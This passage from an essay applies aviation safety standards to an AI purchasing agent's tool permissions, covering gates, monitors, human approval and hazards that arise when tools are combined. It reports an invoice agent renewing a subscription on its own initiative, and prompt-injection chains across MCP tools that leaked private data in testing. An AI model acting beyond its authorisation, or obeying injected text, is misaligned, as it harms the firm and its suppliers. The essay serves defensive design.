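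Because accuracy improved much more than reliability, Rabanser and colleagues conclude that developers need to work on reliability directly instead of expecting it to follow from greater capability. They ran each benchmark with only one agent program around the model, and another program might have given different results.

These tests are far too small to support an assurance level. An agent that completed all 26 customer service tasks perfectly could still have a failure rate of up to about 11% on new ones. If it completed all 165 GAIA tasks, the rate could still be as high as 1.8%. Showing that an agent meets even the weakest limit in the table above, 10⁻³, would take 3,000 tasks without a failure.

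The customer service benchmark also shows how errors in a test can distort its results. Other researchers found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the board. A firm that tested its agent on the original set could have blamed the agent for mistakes in the test.

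### What standards bodies have decided about machine learning

Standards bodies in other industries have faced the same problem with machine learning, and several advise against using it for critical functions. The most influential standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety systems in general and grades them from integrity level 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. It marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4.

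Sovrano and Masetti (2022) explain in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* that the advice exists because AI can make it harder to show that software meets its requirements, has no design faults, behaves predictably and is simple enough to understand and test. They regard the advice as a ban in practice and note that standards for railways, machinery and the process industries take the same position.

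Braband and Schäbe interpret the entry more narrowly, as concerning AI that corrects faults or reconfigures a control system while it is running. If the AI is itself the control system, they would assign its integrity level through the same hazard analysis as for any other system. They would count the trained model's inevitable errors against the system's allowance for random failures, which engineers normally reserve for hardware. A model could then hold an integrity level, but the developer would still have to show that its errors fit within the allowance. Braband and Schäbe expect that to require analysis of the model itself, because a long enough record of failure-free use is hard to obtain.

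IEC 61508 also has a less demanding scale for functions that operate only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. Lohn gives its limits as roughly one failure in ten uses at level 1 and one in 10,000 at level 4. This scale would be misleading for a tool that the agent calls 100 times a day, although limits per use seem a natural fit for tool calls. At one failure in 10,000 uses, even the strictest level would allow a harmful payment every 100 days.

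Lohn also considers treating AI as an operator instead of as software. Pilots and nuclear operators qualify by passing exams and working under supervision, and a firm could put its agent through a similar process. Lohn finds the idea promising but doubts it will be practical soon. One reason is that human operators differ, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake, while a thousand copies of one model share the same weaknesses. But testers can examine one model much more thoroughly than they could a thousand people.

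More specific guidance is gradually appearing. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026), written by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, describes ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety systems. The technical report acknowledges that measures of code coverage don't apply to AI, and recommends protective system designs and monitoring during operation. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. It contrasts the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80–99%, with integrity level 4, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

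A committee formed in 2019 by SAE International and EUROCAE, the European counterpart of RTCA, is preparing guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the guidelines as under development. EUROCAE also plans to publish, no earlier than mid-2027, a companion document on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Many language-model agents are trained partly this way.

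EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the process that would give regulators confidence in a trained model. It commissioned a two-year research project from Airbus Protect and two specialists in testing and validation, LNE and Numalis, to identify concrete ways of complying. All these efforts mainly concern physical systems such as aircraft and trains, so a firm whose AI agent makes purchases can draw ideas from them but won't find a ready-made list of objectives.

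### Arguments instead of fixed objectives

Some safety engineers would drop fixed objectives and require an assurance case, a broader form of safety case that can cover other properties, such as security. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its three parts: claims about the system, evidence for the most basic claims, and an argument showing how those claims together establish the main one.

For the payment tool, the main claim might be that the firm can't lose more than $20,000 before somebody notices. Three smaller claims would support it: a gate blocks payments beyond $20,000 a day, an employee checks the payments every evening, and the agent can't change the gate's settings. The firm could support these with test results, signed review records and an inspection of the agent's credentials. The firm might not need to claim anything about how well the model reads invoices.

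This flexibility is valuable while nobody knows which objectives would suit a language model. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini worried that schemes based on compliance give engineers little incentive to learn what works. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what following the practices for a given level implied about a system's dependability.

A developer who writes an argument also has to decide when it is strong enough. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in one. They took a small part of an argument that an AI model couldn't help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They expect such confidence to be very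 hard to reach, especially for judgments about the future, and a full argument would have many more components. Independent lines of argument for the same claim could make the task easier.

Barrett and colleagues also note that DO-178C specifies how much rigor a given risk requires, while developers of the most advanced AI must decide this for themselves without such a standard. This is the best reason to keep levels, because a firm that wants to use its agent next month has an incentive to find its own argument convincing.

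Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize the safety cases AI researchers have proposed so far. In most of these cases, the argument that a finished system is safe to release is that tests found no dangerous behavior. In aviation, tests are only part of the case, and much of the confidence comes from decisions engineers made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues warn that without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety," a document that merely approves what the developer already intended to do. They also oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards, because a safety case is meant to fit the argument to a particular system and its use.

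A firm that buys access to a model would struggle to meet their standard. It can document how it designed its own gate and instructions, but knows little about how the provider chose the training data or what problems came up during development. Unless the provider shares that information, the firm's argument about the model will rest mostly on tests of the finished product.

A level could also be combined with an argument. The level would set the minimum evidence and who must check it, and the developer would add an argument for why that evidence is enough for the particular permission. Paul and colleagues similarly expect developers to plan their evidence to suit the system's assurance level.

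### An illustrative set of requirements

The table below combines the two for an agent's permissions. It is an example, not an existing standard. The numbers of trials come from applying aviation's limits for minor and major failures to each call.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Trials of the whole agent | Evidence about the host, gate and tool | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | No safety effect | None | None | Nobody |
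| D | Minor | 3,000 representative trials with no harmful failure | Written requirements, and a test of every limit on the permission | The developer |
| C | Major | 300,000 such trials, and a separate set of attacks | As for D, plus detailed requirements and tests that run every statement | A second person checks the hazard assessment and a sample of the scoring |
| B | Hazardous | As for C, but trials alone can't justify the permission | As for C, plus tests of every decision and an argument that this code keeps any harm to major or below | A separate team reviews the argument and repeats some of the trials |
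| A | Catastrophic | As for B | As for B, plus MC/DC and an argument that this code prevents the catastrophe whatever the model does | An outside assessor |

Assurance relies mostly on trials at levels D and C, and mostly on conventional code at levels B and A. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar shift in ordinary safety engineering, where testing and experience can support a modest claim but stronger claims depend increasingly on analysis of the design. A gate can provide the assurance needed at levels B and A only if it is independent of the model.

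For the purchasing agent, reading the supplier database would need level D. A month of supervised use at 100 lookups a day could supply the trials. Sending email and making a single payment would need level C. Simulated payments would be easy to run and score, but judging 300,000 emails would take a lot of work, so the firm might do better to restrict the agent's emails to fixed payment notices and lower the level for email.

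The uncapped payment permission would need level B. To meet that level, the firm would have to show that conventional code limits the harm to major or below, and the obvious way to do that is to add a daily cap. The requirement would push the firm to fix the permission instead of testing the model for longer.

Shell access with production credentials would need level A. No realistic number of trials could show that the model will never issue a destructive command, so the firm would need code that blocks every such command. That code would be very hard to write for a tool as open-ended as a shell, and the firm would probably have to refuse the permission or use the sealed sandbox instead.

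## Independence between the model, the gate and the human approver

A firm might hope that several imperfect safeguards will together provide good protection. The model usually avoids bad payments, a gate blocks some of those it proposes, and an employee may catch others. This reasoning assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An aviation rule lets engineers take less credit for independent parts than multiplying the parts' reliabilities would suggest.

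### How parts of a system can share a level

For each failure condition, engineers list the smallest combinations of failures that could cause it. ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of the guidelines on developing aircraft systems, calls each combination a functional failure set. If one computer could cause a hazardous condition by itself, the set has one member, and that computer needs level B. If two computers would have to fail together, engineers may be able to assign lower levels, provided the two are independent.

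The table follows Beland (2008), in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, a Boeing engineer's presentation of the draft rule at an FAA conference.

| Worst failure condition | One part, or several that aren't independent | Independent parts, option 1 | Independent parts, option 2 | Minimum for any other part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A | Two at B | C |
| Hazardous | B | One at B | Two at C | D |
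| Major | C | One at C | Two at D | None |

Any other part must also meet the level for the worst failure it could cause on its own.

In *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues express the rule numerically, with levels from 4 for A to 0 for E. If the failure condition requires level *k*, either one part must reach *k* or two must reach *k* − 1, and no other part may fall below *k* − 2. They consider this stricter than the equivalent rules in other standards.

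The cheaper option depends on what each level costs. In one example from Sorokos and colleagues, a part costs 50 units at level A, 40 at B, 20 at C and 5 at D. For a catastrophic condition, one part at A and one at C cost 70, while two at B cost 80. At the same prices, the cheaper option for a hazardous condition would be two parts at C, for 40, rather than one at B and one at D, for 45. A real system can have hundreds of thousands of possible allocations, so Sorokos and colleagues wrote software to search for a cheap one. Bieber, Delmas and Seguin had earlier formalized the rules in *DALculus* and built a tool to check allocations.

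Engineers can't use the rule repeatedly to build a critical function out of weak parts. If two Bs could replace an A, and two Cs could then replace each B, four Cs would add up to an A. Beland jokingly calls this "DALgebra." The guidelines prevent it by keeping engineers in the row for the original failure condition, however many times they divide the function. The work of combining two level B parts into a level A function must also meet level A, because a mistake at that stage could defeat both parts.

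### Two kinds of independence

Two parts have functional independence if they do different things under different requirements. For example, wheel brakes and reverse thrust both slow an airliner on the runway, but a mistaken requirement for the brakes need not affect reverse thrust. Two parts have design independence if engineers designed them differently, so that one faulty circuit, programming language or design tool can't make both fail.

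Beland notes that one kind of independence doesn't imply the other. Suppose two teams write separate braking programs from the same specification. The programs may have different bugs, but if the specification gives the wrong speed for applying the brakes, both programs will use it. This may be why Beland says that the rule isn't an endorsement of "n-version programming," in which several teams write the same program and the system compares the results. Conversely, if two independent functions rely on the same component, that component must meet the level for the most severe failure condition.

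*Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes older aircraft in which the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system each had their own computers and exchanged little except sensor and control data, so a fault in one could not easily spread to the others. When several functions share a computer, engineers need partitioning to achieve the same effect. The operating system stops each program from taking another program's processor time or altering its code, data, inputs or outputs.

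Engineers also use common-cause analysis to look for anything that could disable supposedly separate parts at once. The FAA's examples include a lost power supply, a local fire, a mistaken requirement and a failed sensor shared by several systems. The agency pays special attention to causes that could disable both a system and its safeguard, which can be obscure. For example, an intermittent short circuit in the signal that a monitor watches may prevent the monitor from detecting the fault.

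### Why one model behind four tools is a common cause

The same model controls all four of the purchasing agent's tools, so whatever it reads through one tool can affect what it does with another. This is true even if the database, mail server, payment service and shell run on separate computers, which may keep a bug in one from spreading to the others.

Suppose the model confuses two suppliers, Northern Packaging and Northern Packing. It looks up the wrong record, emails the wrong firm to confirm the bank details, and then pays that firm. The email looks like a check on the payment, but it doesn't catch the mistake because the same mistake sent it to the wrong firm.

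Under the aviation rule, a component that contributes to several failure conditions must have a level that satisfies them all. The model would therefore need the level of the most dangerous tool it can call, which is A if the shell has production credentials. Grading database access at level D and payments at level B doesn't isolate one from the other. The separate grades still help decide how thoroughly to check each tool's code and limits, but they can't justify a lower standard for the model.

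The firm could instead run four agents, each with one tool and its own credentials. This would provide some partitioning, because the agent that reads email couldn't make payments, and the payment agent might receive only a supplier number and an amount, not the full text of a message. But if all four agents used the same model, they might all confuse the same two suppliers. Beland similarly warns that aircraft functions running on the same commercial design of computer or network are likely to need careful consideration at level A.

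### A gate that carries level B alone

The payment permission is hazardous because it has no daily cap. If the firm puts a gate between the model and the bank, a hazardous loss requires two failures: the model must propose the payments and the gate must let them through. The aviation rule would let the two meet level B together, but only if the gate reached level B and the model at least level D, or if both reached level C. The model can't earn any of these levels under DO-178C because nobody can trace its weights to requirements. The firm must therefore assume that the model will fail, so the gate must meet level B by itself.

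A more lenient scheme might let the model qualify for level C through trials, so that the gate would also need only C. This would not be worthwhile, because raising a gate of a few dozen lines from C to B takes little extra work, while qualifying the model for C would take 300,000 trials.

The gate could apply three rules:

| Check | Rule | Source of the gate's data |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier is on the approved list, and the account matches the one registered there | A list that the agent can't change |
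| Amount | The payment is more than zero and no more than $5,000 | The payment request |
| Daily cap | This payment and all others in the past 24 hours total no more than $20,000 | The gate's own record |

If the cap reset at midnight, the agent could spend $20,000 just before and another $20,000 just after, so the gate should count spending over the past 24 hours. Two requests checked at the same time could each fit under the cap but together exceed it, so the gate must record one payment before checking the next. If the gate can't read the list or its own record, it should refuse the payment.

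Testing this logic thoroughly is practical. If money is counted in cents, there are about a trillion combinations of payment amount and running total. A computer that checked a million a second would finish in 12 days, and a mathematical proof could be quicker. Beland explains that aviation similarly lets simple parts, such as relays and basic logic devices, count as level A if engineers have validated their requirements and fully tested or analyzed the parts against the relevant failure conditions.

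The gate could also stop working without anyone noticing, since a missing cap makes no difference until the agent overspends. For hidden failures that designers can't eliminate, the FAA favors automatic checks, such as a test before the first flight of the day. The firm could likewise send the gate a $5,001 test request every morning and confirm that it refuses.

The gate is useful only if the agent can't bypass or change it. Only the gate should hold the bank credentials, and the agent must not be able to edit the supplier list, the limits or the gate's code. A shell with production credentials could let the agent get around all of these restrictions, so granting it one would destroy the gate's independence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) suggests specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were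 an untrusted service account. The paper proposes enforcing those restrictions through independent gates that the agent can't waive.

The firm's own procedures can also undermine the gate. If an employee updates the approved list from the agent's summaries of supplier emails, a forged email that the model treats as genuine could put a fraudster's account on the list. The gate would then approve the payment even though it was working correctly.

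### What the gate cannot check

Even a perfect gate enforces only the rules it has.

| Bad payment | Result at the gate |
|---|---|
| $3,200 to a stranger's account | Refused, because the account isn't registered |
| 200 payments of $5,000 in an hour | Stopped after four |
| $4,200 to a supplier who is owed $3,200 | Allowed |
| $3,200 for boxes that never arrived | Allowed |
| $3,200 for an invoice that the firm has already paid | Allowed, unless the gate also records invoice numbers |

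The losses in the last three rows can't exceed $20,000 a day, which is rated major, not hazardous. The gate therefore deals with the worst case, but the firm still needs other evidence about smaller losses.

To catch these payments, the gate would need a way to check whether the invoice is genuine. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem with physical systems. An ordinary navigation system can detect when a drone has left its permitted airspace, so a conventional guard can override the drone's AI. But a guard for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians. If it gets them from the car's own AI, it can't protect a pedestrian whom the AI has missed, so engineers couldn't rely on the guard even if they had verified every line of its code.

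A payment gate that asks the model whether an invoice is genuine has the same weakness. The firm could solve much of the problem by paying only for goods that have both a purchase order and a delivery record entered by warehouse staff. The gate would compare the payment with those two records and wouldn't need to read the invoice. Bloomfield and Rushby give the similar example of an autonomous shuttle bus that no longer needs sophisticated perception because it runs on its own track. Somebody at the firm would have to handle electricity bills and other invoices without a purchase order, and the gate would still miss a false delivery record.

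The gate's refusals can also provide an early warning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest monitoring less serious violations, such as a car repeatedly coming within a meter of pedestrians without hitting anyone. If the gate usually refuses one payment a month and then refuses ten in a day, the firm should find out why, even though no money has been lost.

### A second model as a monitor

Another possible safeguard is a second language model that reviews the agent's actions, as the classifier in Claude Code does. It could read the invoice and the proposed payment and judge whether they look legitimate, which a simple gate can't do.

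Suppose that the agent accepts 1% of forged invoices and that the monitor, tested separately, also misses 1%. If their errors were independent, only one forgery in 10,000 would get past both. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(monitor misses, if the agent missed)

The forgeries that deceive the agent are probably the most convincing ones. If the monitor missed half of those, one forgery in 200 would get through, and the monitor would reduce the losses by half rather than by 99%.

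There is some evidence that models fail together. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents running on the same model showed strong "co-failure," so their individual reliabilities should not be multiplied. Using a different model should help only partly. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, expect some correlation to remain because the most advanced models share much of their training data. The models' errors may also coincide because they examine the same plan.

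Some inputs are also hard for any system to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that on these inputs all the components may fail together, however differently engineers built them. They see no feasible way to confirm independence to the standard that critical systems need, for the same reason that testing can't confirm extremely low failure rates. But they think engineers can establish modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is absent.

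The firm could test this by collecting bad payments that the agent has proposed in trials and showing them to the monitor. If the monitor caught all of the first 30, the firm could be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than about 10% of such cases. This would support a claim that the monitor reduces bad payments tenfold, but not a hundredfold. The result wouldn't apply to invoices that an attacker designs to deceive both models.

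Giving the monitor different information may matter as much as using a different model. Pan and colleagues describe a theoretical result that a chain of agents with no new outside information can do no better than a single ideal decision-maker with the same information. For example, a monitor that only rereads an invoice can correct the agent's mistakes, but it would need other information, such as warehouse records, to have a chance of detecting that the goods never arrived.

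In aviation terms, a monitor from a different provider than the agent's model may have some design independence, but it has little functional independence if the firm gives both models the same policy. For example, if the policy says to trust any invoice from a listed supplier, both models will do so.

A monitor can still be useful without qualifying for a criticality level. Bloomfield and Rushby point to nuclear plants, where a limitation system intervenes when operation approaches the safe limits and a separate shutdown system provides the strong assurance. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Similarly, a monitor could stop many bad payments before they reached the gate or an employee, but the system would still rely on the gate to prevent a hazardous loss.

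### A person as the second safeguard

An employee can check things that neither a gate nor a model can, for example by phoning a supplier. But before aircraft manufacturers take credit for human action, the FAA expects them to verify that the system gives the crew the information they need, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and in complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. If the crew can't do the task reliably, the manufacturer must change the task or the system.

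Many approval prompts would fail these tests. Some never appear, because hosts often default to running destructive tools without asking. Others omit information the approver needs. For example, "Pay Northern Packing $3,200?" looks reasonable to an employee who doesn't know that the invoice came from Northern Packaging. If the agent proposes 200 payments an hour, one employee has 18 seconds to check each.

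Repetition makes careful review harder. Suppose the agent makes 100 payments a day and one in 1,000 is bad. The employee will see a bad payment about once every ten working days, after approving roughly 999 good ones. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. Anthropic's finding that most tool calls appeared to involve a person therefore doesn't show that most received a careful check.

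The consequences depend on how the employee stops paying attention. If they ignore the prompt, the payment doesn't go out and the firm may owe a late fee. If they click "approve" without reading, the safeguard has failed, but the firm's records will show that a person authorized the payment.

The employee and the model may also rely on the same faulty information. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and a wrong action follows even though no single component appears to have failed. The same could happen if the agent wrote the summary that the employee used to approve a payment. It would be safer for the gate to fill in the prompt from the firm's own records, including the registered account name, the purchase order and any recent change to the bank details.

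A firm can reserve prompts for cases that the gate can't decide, such as a new supplier, a changed account or an invoice without a purchase order. If there are five prompts a day instead of 100, the employee has time to phone each supplier. The employee should use a number already on file, because a forged invoice may include the fraudster's number.

The firm can also measure how often employees catch bad payments by occasionally inserting a fake one. An employee who catches 30 out of 30 probably misses fewer than about 10% of similar ones, although people who know they are being tested may be unusually careful. Since the FAA accepts no probabilities for crew error, a strict analogy would give no numerical credit for such a result, but the result would still help the firm decide whether the task is reasonable. At level B, human approval can supplement the gate but can't replace it.

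### A probability bound for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues instead calculate the probability that several layers of protection all work. In their May 2026 paper, they argue that agents need at least three layers because the relevant information becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three residents' rooms and bring water if needed.

- The user layer checks the plan against instructions and policy before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that would disturb residents during rest hours.
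- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may act. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the action as it happens. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, it provides its guarantee with a certain probability. The user layer's guarantee supplies the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee supplies the functional layer's. If U, O and F stand for the three guarantees, the chain rule of probability gives:

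P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, if U holds) × P(F, if U and O hold)

With their illustrative values, the product is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, so about one run in seven would be unsafe. The formula is exact and doesn't assume independence, because each probability is conditional on the layers before it.

However, each of these layers prevents a different kind of harm, so one can't back up another, and the robot is safe only if all three work. When Bensalem and colleagues weaken the operational layer to represent a degraded sensor, the result falls to 0.714. Raising the other two layers to 0.99 wouldn't make up the loss.

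The three-layer formula counts a run as safe only if no layer fails. If common causes make the layers tend to fail in the same runs, fewer runs contain any failure, so the overall probability of safety rises. Common causes have the opposite effect on redundant safeguards. If a gate and a monitor both guard against the same bad payment, it gets through when both fail, and a common cause makes that more likely. A high score from the formula therefore doesn't show that the system has an effective second safeguard.

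Another of the paper's formulas gives an upper bound on the probability that the robot is safe, but Bensalem and colleagues present it as a lower bound. The formula adds the three layers' probabilities of success, subtracts 2, and adds, for each pair of layers, the probability that both fail. Suppose all three layers fail together in 10% of runs and none fails in the rest. The robot is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.

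The mistake is visible in the paper's own example, where the supposed lower bound of 0.830 is higher than the 0.826 given by an exact calculation. The chain rule should also be exact, but it gives 0.857, so the example's inputs can't all describe the same system. The paper's simpler bound, which adds the three separate probabilities and subtracts 2, is sound. It gives 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77, and the probability of safety can't be lower than this.

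Estimating the inputs is harder. Each step an agent takes depends on what came before, and the same instruction can produce different plans, so standard statistical methods don't apply directly. If the layers share a model, its failures may affect several of them. Bensalem and colleagues know of no method that handles all these difficulties together, and they describe their formulas as a target for certification rather than certificates ready for use. Replacing the model would also require new probability estimates.

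The firm can avoid most of this for its hazardous payment failure. If the gate controls the only route to the bank, the agent can exceed the daily cap only when the gate fails. The probability of such a loss therefore can't be higher than the probability that the gate fails, however closely the errors of the model, the monitor and the employee are correlated.

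## Hazards that arise from combinations of tools

The argument's fourth premise is that an assessor can judge permissions one at a time. In the purchasing agent's hazard table, which was made this way, reading the supplier database is rated minor and sending email is rated major. But if the database holds the negotiated prices and bank details of 2,000 suppliers, an agent with both permissions could attach all of it to one email. That leak would be hazardous on the firm's scale, one class above sending email and two above reading the database. The mail server's limit on the number of messages wouldn't prevent it, because the agent needs to send only one.

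A smaller disclosure could happen even if every tool works correctly. An employee asks the agent to negotiate a lower price for boxes. The agent looks up what a rival supplier charges and tells Northern Packaging that another firm offers $1.08 a box. The database returned the right record and the email went to the right address, but the employee's company has broken its promise to keep the rival's prices confidential. Nobody could detect the breach from the email alone, because it depends on which record the price came from.

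OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a combination of tools that creates a hazard without disclosing information. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. If the vendor and the amount are both permitted, a payment gate would allow the payment, and the firm would have a contract that nobody authorized.

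### How many combinations there are

An agent with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of tools. The order of use can also matter, since an agent can disclose what it read from a database by email only if it reads the database before sending the email. The number of ordered chains of *k* different tools is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *k* + 1), which grows much faster with *n* than the number of pairs when *k* is greater than 2.

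| Tools | Pairs | Ordered chains of three | Ordered chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 276 | 12,144 | 255,024 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 970,200 | 94,109,400 |

At ten minutes a pair, an assessor could check the purchasing agent's six pairs in an hour. The 276 pairs in Owiredu-Ashley's simulated 24-tool office would take about 46 hours, and the pairs among 100 tools would take about five months of full-time work. Nobody could check the longer chains individually, and agents can create even more of them by using the same tool more than once.

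Most pairs are harmless, though. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,520 "skills" from a public registry. Skills are bundles of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. A program searched each skill for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and the researchers defined ten dangerous combinations of these capabilities. By this test, 651 skills were safe individually. About 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills completed at least one dangerous combination, most often because one skill could read files and the other could send data out.

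Many of the flagged combinations were false alarms, because the program relied on telltale words and code. After a person checked a sample of 200, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks (95% confidence interval 11–27%). That suggests that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky, or about 8,600 in one registry that a check of individual skills would miss.

A dangerous pair of skills makes harm possible but doesn't necessarily make it more likely. When Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request, the models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a dangerous pair. The pair still belongs in a hazard assessment, however well the model behaves, because severity depends on what the agent could do.

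### Chains of tools in the Model Context Protocol

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured the same problem among MCP tools in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. They studied thefts of private data that take three stages: outside text reaches the agent, the agent reads something private, and the agent sends it out. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers and examined which could carry out at least one stage.

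A language model read the tools' descriptions, and people checked its output. This left 5,666 candidates. The researchers then ran these tools in a real host application to see what they could do, and confirmed 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools in the study.

| What the tool can do | Confirmed tools |
|---|---|
| Only take in outside text | 472 |
| Only read private data | 391 |
| Only send data out | 180 |
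| Two of the three | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

About 98% of the confirmed tools serve only one stage of the theft, and only two tools can carry out all of it alone. Across servers, there are about 38 million ways to choose one tool for each stage. Most users connect only a few of these tools, but three are enough for an attack. Zhao and colleagues assembled ten chains, mostly from popular servers, turned off human approval, and tried each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The chain that never worked combined tools for web pages, work plans and a music collection, which suggests that models are less likely to combine unrelated tools.

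The 8.7% is probably an underestimate. About 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers couldn't easily obtain, and some others didn't run reliably.

### Starting from the loss

Engineers already use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in aviation and for self-driving vehicles. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) explains that STPA is based on the idea that most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed, rather than with a broken part.

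Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map which parts of the system control which others, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. The action might be missing when needed, happen when it shouldn't, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. They then write a constraint to prevent each unsafe action. Asking about order is especially useful for agents, because an email that would be harmless before the agent opens the database may disclose data afterwards.

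Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the method to agents with one narrow task. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts and can list events, change an event and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, and its email to colleagues reveals the appointment, even though there is no attacker and all three tools work correctly.

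To anticipate this, Doshi and colleagues would start with the people affected. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely notice, so another is a delay in hearing about a change. The developers work out which actions by the agent could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements. Here there are two:

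- Emails about a change may include only essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user explicitly authorizes it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

The second requirement is easy to overlook when grading tools by how dangerous they are. Removing the email tool would prevent the leak, but the agent could then no longer tell colleagues that a meeting had moved.

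A model may interpret these requirements differently from one day to the next, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules that a separate program can enforce. The first becomes an information-flow rule, which restricts where data can go. An event's details are private from anyone not attending, anything derived from them is at least as private, and an email can't include data that is private from its recipient. The second becomes an ordering rule, which requires one email to each attendee directly after every change.

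The program enforces such rules in four tiers. The last column applies the same tiers to the purchasing agent.

| Tier | What the program does | Calendar agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Always refuses | Putting private details in an email | Sending one supplier's prices to another |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Notifying each attendee after a change | Notifying the supplier after a payment |
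| Allowlist | Proceeds without asking | Sending each attendee the first notice | Reading the record of the supplier who sent the invoice |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email | Sending a contract to a new supplier |

To apply the rules, the program has to know which data is private. MCP's optional hints don't provide this information, so Doshi and colleagues would require servers to label what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A label could also be "unsure," which would prompt a question to the user. A firm can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but it would need to vet or certify those from other vendors.

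Private data is harder to track once the model has read it. Any record in the model's input may influence anything it writes afterwards, and a program can't reliably determine which sentence came from which record. The most cautious rule would ban all email after the agent has listed events. This would prevent leaks but also block the notices needed to meet the second requirement, because the agent has to list events to find a conflict. Less restrictive options include hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or allowing only approved templates.

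Doshi and colleagues checked their rules with Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Its analyzer examines every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. It found none after the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

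However, the analyzer checked a simplified description rather than a working agent. It can't rule out a leak in a longer sequence, and its result doesn't cover a tool with a wrong label or a tool call that bypasses the rules. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program to intercept real tool calls or measured how often it would interrupt users.

STPA also takes a lot of work, which Tetteh and colleagues consider the main obstacle to wider use. They and others have language models draft the analysis for an engineer to review. In their tests, models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. The engineer still has to check each one, because models sometimes cite safety standards that don't exist or write constraints too vague to test.

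### Limits on sets of capabilities

A simpler approach is to forbid certain capabilities from coming together. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers working on the browser to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts this to agents. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

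- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example through human approval. The purchasing agent has all three because it reads suppliers' invoices, can open the database, and can send email and money. The firm could divide the work between two sessions, so that the session that opens the database and makes the payment never sees the invoice's text. Meta also lets an agent change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could search the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

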